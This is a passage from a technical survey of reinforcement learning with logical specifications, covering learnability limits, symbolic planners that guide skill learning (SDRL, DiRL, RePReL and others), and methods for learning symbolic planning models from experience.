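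Long-run average rewards do better. If a reward machine gives 1 at every step after the first visit to b, the average reward equals the probability of reaching b. But Alur and colleagues showed that for GF b, no single reward machine that reads only labels works in every MDP. As with the cautious and reckless policies, the average depends on how often the robot visits b, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

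They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that it could, using the translation to average rewards described earlier. It also shows why the machine needs memory. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, every successful policy ends with the car staying at home forever, and so does the policy of never leaving home. When rewards depend only on the current move, all these policies have the same long-run average, so a learner could not use it to tell success from failure even if it knew all the probabilities.

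This translation does not produce a PAC algorithm either, because average rewards are not PAC-learnable. It does show that a learner can approach the best policy in the limit without knowing the probabilities in advance, which settled another of Alur and colleagues' open questions.

### What extra information buys

A guarantee after finitely many steps becomes possible if the user can supply something that rules out very small values of p, or if she changes the task so that they hardly matter. In the corridor, the options are:

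| What the user supplies | What follows about p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transition graph, which shows every possible move | Whether p is 0 | The learner can choose correctly at once |
| A lower limit of 0.0001 on all non-zero probabilities | p is 0 or at least 0.0001 | About 30,000 clean trials justify A with 95 per cent confidence |
| A limit of 1,000 steps on the recurrence time | p is 0 or at least about 0.003 | About 1,000 clean trials are enough |
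| A deadline or a discount factor | Nothing, but small values hardly matter | A guarantee for a different task |
| Nothing | Nothing | A correct policy only in the limit |

Fu and Topcu's learner uses the transition graph and a time horizon, and Brázdil and colleagues' learner uses the lower limit on probabilities. Discounted logics and geometric LTL belong with the discount factor because they also weaken the meaning of "always".

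Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) introduced the recurrence time in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Under any policy with one fixed action per state, the robot eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in such a set twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest ε-recurrence time of any of these policies. After that many steps, the robot will probably continue its recent behaviour forever.

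In the dangerous corridor, the robot ends up stuck in c but may take a long time to get there. With p at one in a million and ε = 0.05, the recurrence time is about three million steps. A user who knows that the recurrence time is at most 1,000 steps has already excluded this corridor.

Perez and colleagues' algorithm explores much as Fu and Topcu's does, treating whatever it has not tried often enough as a success. It runs each policy for T steps from the start, and stops when the policy can no longer reach an action that needs more trials within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities, and the algorithm doesn't need the transition graph.

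The user still has to supply T. Perez and colleagues give an upper limit on T based on the smallest non-zero probability, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of states. If that probability and ε are both 0.1, the limit is about three million steps for five states and 600 billion for ten. Their method is therefore most useful when somebody knows from experience how quickly the system settles.

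Another option is to give a weaker guarantee. In 2019 Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger published a learning algorithm that runs for as long as the user allows and then returns a policy with a bound on its error. The bound may be as large as 1, which is uninformative because it holds for any policy.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) have the learner guess the smallest non-zero probability. At stage k, it assumes that this probability is at least 1/2^k and aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. If the true minimum is one in a million, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within that error is optimal. The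 failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

After some stage, then, every policy the learner produces is optimal. This is stronger than the earlier result on average rewards, which showed only that the policies' values approach the optimum. The proof covers goals of reaching a state, and the product construction extends it to LTL. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. But neither the learner nor the user can tell whether that stage has passed, and at an early stage the dangerous corridor usually looks just like the safe one.

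### Wrong labels and hidden states

So far the learner has always known which propositions are true. In a real building, it has to rely on a detector to label them, and the detector makes mistakes. Suppose the task is to visit a and then b, and the detector for a gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps. The automaton moves to *a seen* at the first false alarm and never goes back. If the robot stays away from a for 100 steps, there is a 63 per cent chance that the automaton has recorded a visit. The robot can then collect its reward by going straight to b.

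More training may make this worse, because the robot can learn to linger wherever false alarms are common. It cannot discover the mistake from its rewards, since they come from the same labels. No amount of training can overcome this limit unless someone can check some of the labels by other means. If the errors are independent, requiring three positive readings in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to one in a million for any three given readings. Repetition does not help when the same error occurs every time, for example when the detector always mistakes a certain poster for room a.

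Research on synthesis offers another partial remedy. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024) let the user mark certain inputs as unreliable and add a backup goal. The strategy must achieve the main goal if the readings are right, and the backup goal even if the unreliable readings are wrong. In one example, a hiker wants to eat every harmless berry on a trail but may misjudge which ones are poisonous. Her backup goal is not to be ill at the end. If a medicinal herb grows along the way, she can pick it, eat the berries and take the medicine last. Without the herb, no strategy can guarantee both goals.

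In the worst case, this problem is no harder than ordinary LTLf synthesis. But the user has to know which inputs may be wrong, and the synthesiser needs a complete description of how berries, herbs and illness behave, which a learner lacks at the start.

Most of these methods also assume that the robot observes its state. Suppose two corridors look identical, and turning left leads to a in one and to c in the other. The automaton records what the robot has done but not which corridor it is in, so a policy that depends only on the automaton and the current view must turn the same way in both. One remedy is to track the set of states consistent with the observations so far. Hagemeier and colleagues do this for the states of an automaton. With n states there can be 2^n such sets, or about a million for n = 20.

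Hidden states limit what both planners and learners can do in principle, even when the planner has a complete model. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) studies MDPs with uncertain probabilities and partly hidden states. For omega-regular objectives, several of the resulting problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance, though many particular cases remain solvable.

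### Large state spaces, accidents and change

The number of states limits learning in practice. PAC bounds are polynomial in that number, but thirty facts that can each be true or false give about a billion states. If the learner needs 100 trials of each of four actions in every state, it needs about 430 billion trials. Neural networks reduce the need for data by applying what they learn in one state to similar ones, but the guarantees above no longer apply, because they depend on separate counts for each state and action.

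Accidents are a more fundamental problem. Both impossibility proofs, and the 100,000 trials in the corridor, assume that the learner can return to the start after a failure. Suppose instead that the robot gets one attempt and faces two identical doors, one leading to b and the other to c. A planner with the floor plan succeeds with probability 1. If either arrangement is possible, no learner can guarantee a success probability above 0.5, because it can only find out where a door leads by going through it, and that may take it to c.

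A shield can prevent such accidents, but only if an engineer has already modelled the danger. Training in a simulator makes failures harmless, but the simulator's probabilities may differ slightly from the real ones. For discounted rewards, a small enough difference causes only a small loss. But Alur and colleagues give an example of a safety formula for which the best policy in a slightly wrong model never satisfies the formula in the real system, although another policy always would. This happens however small the error is.

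Finally, the environment has to keep behaving as it did during training. Suppose the door to b was open on 90 per cent of the robot's visits, and the building manager then starts locking it. The robot could not have learned of her decision from any amount of earlier data, so this too is a limit in principle. A GR(1) specification lists its assumptions, and a program can check them while the robot works. A learned policy has no such list, but the user can compare recent events with the training data. If the door were still open on 90 per cent of visits, and the visits were independent, the probability of finding it shut ten times in a row would be one in ten billion. After such a run, the robot can stop relying on its policy and start learning again.

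If the manager is an opponent with a known set of moves, the learner can prepare for all of them by treating the problem as a game. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) studies games in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. The method needs an upper bound L on the average number of steps the first player takes to reach the goal when responding optimally to any strategy of the opponent. It then replaces the endless game with one of H = 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which changes the relevant probability of success by at most ε/2. For L = 50 and ε = 0.1, H is 1,020. The shorter game is finitary, so learning with a guarantee becomes possible again. But the learner has to be given L, and the guarantee covers only the moves that the game's rules allow.

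## Symbolic planners that direct reinforcement learning of skills

If a long task gives a reward only near the end, a learner may never reach it by trial and error. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player has to climb down to a key and carry it back up to a door. This takes more than 200 moves, and the player earns the first points on reaching the key. A person can describe the route in one sentence, but that description leaves out which buttons to press.

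Some systems therefore divide the work between a planner and reinforcement learning. A person writes a rough symbolic model, with facts such as "the player has the key" and actions that change them. The planner uses this model to produce a sequence of subgoals. Reinforcement learning then finds a skill for each subgoal, which is a low-level policy with conditions for starting and stopping. In some of these systems, the planner also changes the plan when a skill performs poorly.

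### From fixed plans to revised ones

Malcolm Ryan's work on teleo-operators, published in 2002, was an early example. A teleo-operator describes a behaviour by the conditions in which it can start and the result it should bring about, and the robot learns how to carry out the behaviour. Matthew Grounds and Daniel Kudenko followed in 2005 with PLANQ. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (2018) explains that in PLANQ a planner chooses the abstract actions and a separate Q-learner learns how to perform each one.

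In 2008, Marek Grześ and Kudenko used the plan to supply extra rewards instead. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), which is higher the later the state comes in the plan. A move from s to s′ then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Suppose that picking up a key raises the potential from 0 to 1 and that γ = 0.9. Picking up the key earns 0.9. Dropping it at the next step costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the robot gains nothing by picking the key up and dropping it over and over. This kind of reward, called plan-based reward shaping, speeds up learning when the plan is good and doesn't change which policies are optimal. A bad plan can still send the robot the wrong way for a long time.

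Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2018) point out in *PEORL* that systems like Ryan's made their plan once and did not revise it. PEORL alternates between planning and learning. In one test, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid lost a point for every move and earned 20 for delivering its passenger, or 30 if it had visited a certain square on the way. The symbolic model didn't include this bonus, so a planner without learning took the shortest route every time and never found it. PEORL tried longer routes, found the bonus and changed its plan. On a larger grid, it also learned to avoid squares with heavy penalties and to use the right force on a door.

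When there was no bonus, the planner without learning did best, because the shortest plan was already optimal. PEORL needed about 1,000 episodes to settle on the same plan.

### SDRL and the first room

PEORL stored its values in tables, which is impractical when each state is an image. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) kept the planner but trained neural networks to perform the skills from screen pixels.

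The hand-written symbolic model for *Montezuma's Revenge* has six locations: the middle platform, the door, two lower ladders, the key, and a spot beside a rotating skull. Its rules describe how the player moves between locations and whether the player has the key. A hand-written perception program recognises objects on the screen and checks whether a picture matches a symbolic state. For example, it treats the key as picked up if the box around the player overlaps the box around the key.

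Every symbolic step from s to s′ then defines a skill, which can start in any picture that matches s and stops when the picture matches s′. The learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching s′ and −1 if the player dies. Because this reward is based on the step's symbolic effect, it arrives much earlier than the game's own reward.

The planner also needs to know which skills are worth using. Lyu and colleagues score each subtask g by how well the player has learned it:

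- If the skill succeeded in fewer than 90 per cent of the last 100 episodes, the score r is −100.
- Otherwise, r is the reward that the environment gives while the skill runs.

A method called R-learning, which is designed for average rewards, uses these scores to estimate R(s, g), the long-term value of choosing g in s. It also estimates a gain for each subtask, which at convergence is

ρ(s, g) = r + max R(s′, ·) − max R(s, ·).

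The gain is the subtask's own score plus the change in the player's prospects. A plan's quality is the sum of its gains. If the plan passes through s₀, s₁, …, sₖ, all the intermediate R terms cancel, leaving

quality = total of the scores + max R(sₖ, ·) − max R(s₀, ·).

Every plan starts in s₀ and ends with no subtasks remaining, so the plan with the highest quality also has the highest total score.

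The whole system repeats four steps:

1. The planner looks for a plan whose quality is higher than that of the previous plan.
2. The player practises each of the plan's subtasks, and the networks learn from the attempts.
3. The program updates the scores and gains.
4. The planner receives the new gains, and the system stops if no better plan exists.

Untried subtasks start with a very large gain, so the planner, like Fu and Topcu's, has a reason to explore them.

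The model gave 13 possible subtasks, which fared as follows:

| Subtasks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Platform to right ladder, to left ladder, to key; the same three steps back; platform to door with the key | All seven learned and used in the final plan |
| Right ladder to the spot beside the skull | Reached 90 per cent success, then fell to 0 |
| Beside the skull to key; platform to door without the key | Learned, but of no use in the final plan |
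| Right ladder to key; key to right ladder; right ladder to door with the key | Never learned |

After about 500,000 samples, SDRL had a plan to fetch the key, which scores 100 points. By about 1.5 million samples it had settled on the full plan, which also opens the door and scores 400. Each of the seven skills in that plan succeeded every time. The comparison system, hDQN, also learned subtasks and a policy for choosing among them, but it had no symbolic planner and still could not reliably score 400 after about 2.5 million samples. Both results come from the first room only, and the SDRL curve averages ten runs.

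It is unclear how much of this lead came from the hand-written symbols. Lyu and colleagues supplied the six locations, the rules connecting them and the perception program, and they did not test the system with any of these removed. The two systems also had different subtasks. In hDQN a subtask was tied to an object, such as the key, while in SDRL it also had a fixed starting place, which made it easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues give this as one reason why their results varied less from run to run. Without a test of hDQN with the same 13 subtasks, the planner's contribution to the saving of a million samples or more cannot be separated from that of the hand-written knowledge.

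Lyu and colleagues prove that if R-learning converges and the loop stops, the final plan is optimal. But the PEORL paper had described convergence for this kind of two-level learning as an open question. The plan is also optimal only among those the symbols can express, scored with the skills the player has learned.

In PEORL, the user gives the planner a goal, whereas SDRL's planner only looks for plans of higher quality. In another taxi test, a coupon was worth 10 points and the reward for delivering the passenger fell from task to task. From the eighth task onwards, collecting the coupon and leaving the passenger gave the highest reward. SDRL switched to this policy, while PEORL kept delivering passengers because its goal required it. Lyu and colleagues count this in SDRL's favour, but a user who needs the passenger delivered might prefer PEORL.

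### New goals, new objects and learned costs

In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) wanted to let users give a learner new tasks without writing new rewards. In an office, for example, the user lists the facts that should be true at the end, such as that the robot has delivered coffee and mail. A program turns the list into a reward function, a planner produces a plan, and the robot can reuse skills from earlier tasks. They report that their approach learns good policies for unseen tasks up to ten times faster than standard reinforcement learning.

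They also show which rewards are safe to generate. Suppose that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. If every step before the goal carries a penalty and there is no discounting, the best policy reaches the goal with the lowest expected total penalty. With discounting, the best policy may never reach the goal. If γ = 0.9, losing 1 point at every step forever adds up to only 10, so a robot scores better by wandering forever than by taking a single penalty of 20 on the way to its goal.

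They state that with a single discounted reward of 1 at the goal, the best policy minimises the expected number of steps, but this is not always true. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes either 2 or 20, with equal probability. The second takes 11 steps on average, but with γ = 0.9 its expected discounted reward is about 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the first. The claim is correct when every route has a fixed length.

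*RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) made skills transferable between objects. Its planner breaks a large task into actions with variables, such as pickup(X) and drop(X), and the user states which facts can influence each action. In a taxi task, for example, picking up passenger 1 depends on the locations of the taxi and that passenger, but not on passenger 2 or anyone's destination.

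This makes the learning problem much smaller. On a 5 by 5 grid with two passengers and four stops, the taxi can be in 25 places. Each passenger can be at one of the stops or in the taxi, and can have any of the four stops as a destination. That gives 25 · (5 · 4)² = 10,000 states, but a skill for picking up one passenger needs only the locations of the taxi and that passenger, which give 25 · 5 = 125 states. The same skill also works for a third passenger. If the user's statements are correct, each skill is optimal for its own subgoal, but Kokel and colleagues don't guarantee that the skills together are optimal for the whole task. They report better results than Illanes and colleagues' system in four domains. In *Deep RePReL*, Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues tested a later version that uses deep reinforcement learning in two domains.

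All the systems so far need someone to describe the actions. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, need only a specification of the task. In their language the errand with a, b and c is

(achieve a; achieve b) ensuring "outside c".

DiRL takes specifications that combine tasks using a semicolon, which means "and then", and the operator "or". It turns each specification into a graph whose nodes are regions to reach and whose edges are skills to learn. The graph has no loops, so it cannot represent a patrol that goes on forever.

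Each edge has weight −log P, where P is the probability that the learned skill succeeds. Adding weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. DiRL searches for this path with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and trains a skill only when the search needs its weight.

In one example used to illustrate DiRL, a robot has to visit room 1 or room 2, then room 3. Suppose it learns to reach room 1 with probability 0.9 and room 2 with probability 0.95. DiRL first examines the room with the smaller negative log-probability, which is room 2 (0.05, against 0.11 for room 1). It tries to train a skill from there to room 3, but the way is blocked, so a robot that had committed itself to the easier first step would be stuck. DiRL then trains a skill from room 1 to room 3, which succeeds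 with probability 0.8. The path through room 1 therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, which corresponds to a negative log-probability of 0.33.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a path with cost C satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−C). They tested DiRL and several other learners, including two based on reward machines, on five increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building. DiRL learned all five, while none of the others got past the second. The number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also did well on tasks in which a simulated arm picks up a block and puts it down elsewhere.

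The four systems differ mainly in what the user has to write:

| System | The user writes | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL | Actions and their effects | Finds its own goal from the rewards | May abandon the task the user had in mind |
| Illanes and colleagues | Actions, effects and a goal | Generates rewards for new goals | Learned skills don't affect the planning |
| RePReL | The same, with rules for dividing tasks and statements of what matters | Reuses skills for new objects | No guarantee for the whole task |
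| DiRL | A task specification | Plans with measured success rates and gives a lower bound | Follows one fixed path through the graph |

DiRL trains each skill to respect conditions such as "outside c", but unlike a shield it doesn't prevent violations during training.

### When the symbols and the skills disagree

*Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) uses a household robot to show how a reasonable model can mislead a learner. The robot has to pick up a red key, recharge its battery, open a door and reach a spot in the next room. The user's model has three mistakes. It allows any key to open the door, leaves out the battery, and assumes the door stays open after the robot goes through.

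The last mistake creates a symbolic step that no skill can perform. In the model, going through the door leaves the robot in the next room with the door open, but the door actually closes behind the robot. A skill that stops only when the robot is in the next room and the door is open therefore never stops successfully, however long the robot practises. SDRL would eventually give this step a score of −100 and look for another plan, but it would find none if every plan goes through the door. In *SAGE* (2022), a plan fails when one of its steps runs out of time, and a separate controller chooses the planner's goals. This keeps the robot from practising the step forever, but the robot still can't complete it.

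The other two mistakes are harder to detect, because the skills appear to work. A robot trained to pick up a key learns to pick up the nearest one, which doesn't fit the door. If it has the right key, it learns to go straight to the door and open it, but its battery is flat by the time it has done so. Each skill achieves its symbolic effect, perhaps with a success rate of 100 per cent, but leaves the robot in a state from which the next skill can't succeed.

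DiRL deals with part of this problem by training each skill from the states that the earlier skills actually reach. This helps only if the next skill can be learned from those states, which is impossible if the robot arrives with a flat battery. DiRL may also keep the wrong route to a region. Suppose that one route reaches the door with probability 0.95 but leaves the robot with little charge, so that the next skill succeeds half the time. Another route reaches it with probability 0.9 and leaves the battery full, so that the next skill succeeds with probability 0.9. DiRL keeps the first route because it is more likely to reach the door, and the overall probability of success is 0.475 instead of 0.81. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that their search is only a heuristic, because the probability of completing an edge depends on how the robot reached its starting point.

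A plan with few symbolic steps can also be long or impossibly hard to carry out. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model allows a plan with only four steps: platform to right ladder, right ladder to key, back to the ladder, and on to the door. The plan that worked has seven. A planner that counted steps would choose the four-step plan, although the player never learned the last three of those steps. SDRL's scores and DiRL's costs correct this, but both methods have to use samples on a bad step before they can reject it.

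### Several skills for the same subgoal

Guan and colleagues require much less of the symbolic model. The goal facts must hold only in actual goal states, and at least one successful run must make facts true in the order given by some symbolic plan. The planned actions need not be possible. The household model meets these conditions because a robot that succeeds first gets a key, then opens the door, then reaches the next room.

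They extract *landmarks* from such a model, which are facts that every symbolic plan has to make true, such as having a key and having the door open. The one plan that matches a successful run must also include these landmarks, so the robot doesn't have to identify which plan is right.

It then learns several skills for each landmark and earns more if they end in different states. When skill z makes the landmark true by reaching state s, its reward is

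1 + α log p(z | s),

where p(z | s) is the probability that a robot found in s got there with skill z. The second term is never positive, and Guan and colleagues limit it so that the total stays above 0. Reaching the landmark is thus always better than missing it. If two skills both open the door with a flat battery equally often, each earns 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.31 with α = 1. If one of them learns to recharge first, each is the only skill that reaches its final state, and both earn 1. The learner finds the charged state without any symbol for the battery.

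A higher-level learner then tries different combinations of skills and receives a reward only when the robot reaches the final goal. Although both skills open the door, the learner can discover that the useful one is the one that recharges the robot before opening it.

They tested the method in the household, in a crafting game in which the robot needs more wood than it does in the model, and in a modified version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the modified game, the player needs two keys, one of them hidden. The ladder breaks after one use, so the player has to go down through a tube and save the ladder for the way back. A model based on the original game would leave all of this out.

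The method solved all the tasks with high success rates over ten runs, and every comparison system failed. One of those systems used the same landmarks and learners but only one skill per landmark. It picked up the nearest key, collected one piece of wood and broke the ladder on the way down. The method's success therefore depended on the diversity of its skills, at least in these domains. Guan and colleagues had chosen the errors in the models to illustrate the problem, so the experiments don't show how often real models contain such errors.

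The extra skills also make the higher-level choice harder. Four skills for each of five landmarks give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. The user doesn't know in advance how many skills are needed, so Guan and colleagues suggest adding them until no new final states appear. The method also relies on a correct test for each fact. If the perception program mistakes a shut door for an open one, the added skills will also leave the door shut.

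### Recent systems and language models

*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) builds on RePReL for tasks with several agents. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025) trains one policy to follow many LTL instructions and lets the mapping between symbols and states vary, so "near the machine" can mean within one metre on one day and within two metres on the next. In simulated navigation and inspection tasks, including long ones, the policy did better than the methods it was compared with.

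Language models are another source of symbolic knowledge. In 2022, Michael Ahn and colleagues had a language model estimate how useful each of a robot's skills would be as the next step in carrying out an instruction. They multiplied this estimate by a learned estimate of the skill's chance of success in the robot's current state, so the robot avoided steps that sounded sensible but were impossible in that state. This resembles DiRL's use of success rates, but the method chooses one step at a time instead of searching for the best complete path.

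Bo Liu and colleagues kept the symbolic planner in LLM+P, a 2023 system. A language model translates a problem into PDDL, and an ordinary planner solves it using a human-written description of the actions. LLM+P found optimal plans for most of the test problems, while a language model planning by itself usually failed to produce a working plan. The tests covered planning but not skill learning, and the results are for the language models of 2023.

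Guan and colleagues list language models among the possible sources of approximate symbolic advice. A language model can save the user from writing down the doors and keys, but its advice may miss that a particular robot has a small battery or that a particular door closes by itself, which the robot can learn only by trying. *Creativity of AI* (2021) goes further and learns the planning model itself.

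## Learning the symbolic model from experience

The household robot ran out of power because the person who wrote its symbolic model left out the battery. A robot might avoid such mistakes by building the model from its own experience, but it first needs to know which facts to include. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) answer this for a robot that already has a set of skills. Its symbols should describe where each skill can start and where it ends, because planning with those skills requires nothing else.

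Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. Its cameras and joints may produce thousands of numbers, which makes its skills hard to program. But once it has the skills to approach the key, pick it up, approach the lock and open it, four facts are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

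### Which symbols a plan needs

In this theory, a symbol is a name for a set of low-level states. For example, "the cupboard is open" names the set of all combinations of camera image and joint positions in which the cupboard is open. The robot also needs a test for whether its current state belongs to the set.

Take a plan with two skills, o₁ and o₂, and let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which they can start. The robot begins somewhere in a set Z, and Z₁ is the set of states in which o₁ may leave it. The robot is certain to be able to carry out the plan exactly when

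Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂.

Each additional skill in a plan adds one condition, and the goal is treated as a final skill that can start only in goal states. Konidaris and colleagues conclude that we can use a model to test every plan if it can represent each skill's starting set and we can calculate from it where the skill leads. Since the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, any other correct test must be equivalent to this one.

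Calculating Z₁ can be arbitrarily hard, but it is easy if a skill ends in the same set of states, E₁, wherever it starts, because E₁ can then replace Z₁. The program checks whether Eᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ for every pair of skills and draws a graph of the pairs that pass. Every path in the graph is a feasible sequence of skills. The skill "walk through the door you are facing" ends in different sets of states depending on the door, but the robot can split it into one skill per door.

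Most skills also change only part of the world. Picking up a bottle changes the arm and the bottle but not the cupboard door. The program therefore records which variables each skill changes and keeps the others unchanged, as PDDL does, so it can write the finished model in PDDL. In the worst case, this model is exponentially larger than the list of skills.

The symbols a robot needs depend on its skills as well as on the room. A robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while one that follows the walls and stops at corners needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

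### From sets to probabilities

Konidaris and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulated playroom with 20 skills and a state of 33 numbers. They wrote the sets by hand, and a program turned them into 20 symbols in about half a second. An ordinary planner, FF, then found a 13-step plan in 2.77 milliseconds. A simple search on the sets themselves took 3.15 seconds, partly because it searched less efficiently than FF, visiting 667 states instead of 30.

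A program then learned each set from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. The results looked right but were useless for planning. The skill that moves the hand to a button stops within 0.05 units of it, and the skill that presses the button can start anywhere within that distance. If the program learns 0.051 for the first skill and 0.050 for the second, the set of states where the first stops is no longer inside the set where the second can start, so the planner cannot guarantee that the robot can press the button.

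They solved this by replacing the sets with probabilities. For each skill, a classifier estimates the probability that the skill can start in a given state, and a distribution describes where it ends. A plan's chance of success is the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that skill i can start after the earlier skills have run. The mismatch of 0.001 now slightly lowers the plan's estimated chance of success instead of ruling the plan out.

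The full procedure has five steps:

1. The robot runs its skills and records the state before and after each one, along with which skills could start.
2. A program groups each skill's results by the variables that changed and the values they reached. If two groups have similar starting states, it merges them into one version of the skill with several possible outcomes.
3. It trains a classifier for each version's precondition and fits a distribution to each outcome.
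4. It groups variables that the same skills change, and creates a symbol for each distinct distribution over a group.
5. It estimates, by sampling, how likely each version is to be able to start under each relevant combination of symbols. It writes the results in PPDDL, a form of PDDL with probabilities.

### A computer game and a robot

In the *Treasure Game*, the player has to work two handles, find a key, open a door, take some treasure and return to the start. The learner had nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left, and ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times. It then split the nine skills into 39 versions and produced 30 symbols and 345 rules. One rule correctly records that a jump to a certain ledge succeeds only about half the time. A standard planner then needed 35 milliseconds to find a policy for reaching the key and 181 milliseconds for the whole game, which takes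 at least 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 basic moves. The learner received nine numbers giving the positions of the player, key and treasure and the state of the handles and lock, so it did not have to interpret the screen.

The second experiment used a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright light in the cupboard blinded its sensor, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. These constraints were not written into the robot's skills. The robot received depth images, its position on a map and its joint angles, and a program compressed these data to 30 numbers.

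After 167 skill executions, the program had learned 12 operators, and the planner solved both test problems in 5 milliseconds or less. In one plan, the robot opened the cooler, went to switch off the light and open the cupboard, and then returned to take the bottle from the cooler. Konidaris and colleagues chose the 167 executions by hand to cover the important cases, and they give no success rate over repeated runs.

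The learned model also contained mistakes. It gave the robot a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch by driving to the cupboard, because of an error in compressing one image. It also gave opening the cooler an 8 per cent chance of failure, but this reflected a real event, as the lid had bounced shut on one of 13 attempts. The model represents both as unlikely outcomes, so only someone who knows the room can tell which one should be deleted.

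A less obvious weakness is that the model has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". With one bottle and three possible places, the program could infer this from an empty cooler and an empty hand. But if somebody takes the bottle away, the model still predicts that the robot can pick it up from the cupboard.

These symbols are also specific to one task, a limitation that *Learning Portable Representations* aims to remove. An agent can also learn the skills itself instead of getting them from a designer. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposes learning skills, deriving symbols from them, and then learning higher-level skills in the new symbolic representation. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies the 2018 procedure to skills that a simulated agent learned on its own.

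### Starting from predicates, images or demonstrations

A learner that already has some predicates can focus on learning what its actions do. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) uses a simulated blocks world with realistic physics, in which towers could topple and the gripper often failed. The program received a few basic predicates, including on(X, Y), and learned rules that list an action's possible outcomes with their probabilities. The rules group rare or messy results, such as the many ways a tower can collapse, into a single outcome called "noise".

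The program searches for the rules with the highest score. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the rules assign to the observed results, minus half a point for each fact in the rules. In one example, the robot tries three times to put a block on another. Treating all three results as noise scores −21, while the final two rules score −4.6. Under these rules, the block lands on its target if the target is clear, and otherwise lands on the block above the target or on the table, with equal probability.

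The program also defines new predicates in terms of old ones and keeps those that improve the rules. From on(X, Y) it defined "clear", "above" and "height". According to one learned rule, if the gripper tries to pick up a small block that is on top of another, it lifts both blocks 80 per cent of the time.

Pasula and colleagues tested the rules by using them to build high stacks. Doing nothing earned an average reward of 9.2, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. The learned rules came close to the person's score and did about as well as rules with hand-written concepts. Without the noise outcome, or without concepts such as height, the rules did no better than doing nothing. But the program read on(X, Y) directly from the simulator, and Pasula and colleagues call their assumption of a completely observable world "ultimately indefensible".

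LatPlan starts without predicates. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, gave it pairs of unlabelled images showing a puzzle before and after a move. A neural network learns to compress each image into a string of bits and to rebuild the image from them. During training, the network's internal values approach 0 or 1, so a planner can use them as propositions. Given pictures of the start and the goal, LatPlan searches for a path between the two bit strings and turns each step back into a picture.

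One version of Latplan writes the moves in PDDL, but it must first be given every possible move. The 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a 3 by 3 frame, has 967,680. A second version learns the actions from a small sample of moves, but stores them in neural networks, which a PDDL planner cannot use. The later *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) produces PDDL, with predicates named z0, z1 and so on, but it still requires a single goal state and training images drawn evenly from the whole environment.

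*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022), by Tom Silver and colleagues, instead chooses predicates that make planning fast. In bilevel planning, an outer search picks abstract actions, such as grasping a cup, and an inner search samples exact grips and positions until one works. The predicate "the hand is empty" helps the outer search avoid impossible actions. "The cup is to the left of the lamp" may be just as easy to predict but usually doesn't help. Measuring the planning time for every set of predicates would take far too long because each set requires training neural networks, so Silver and colleagues estimate it from demonstrations. After choosing the predicates, the program learns the operators and the samplers.

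| Method | Given | Learned | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konidaris and colleagues | Skills, and a test of which can start now | Symbols, preconditions and effects | Only after looking at sample states for each numbered symbol |
| Pasula and colleagues | Basic predicates and actions | Probabilistic rules and new predicates | Yes |
| Asai and Fukunaga | Pairs of images | Bits and a model of the moves | The pictures, but not the bits |
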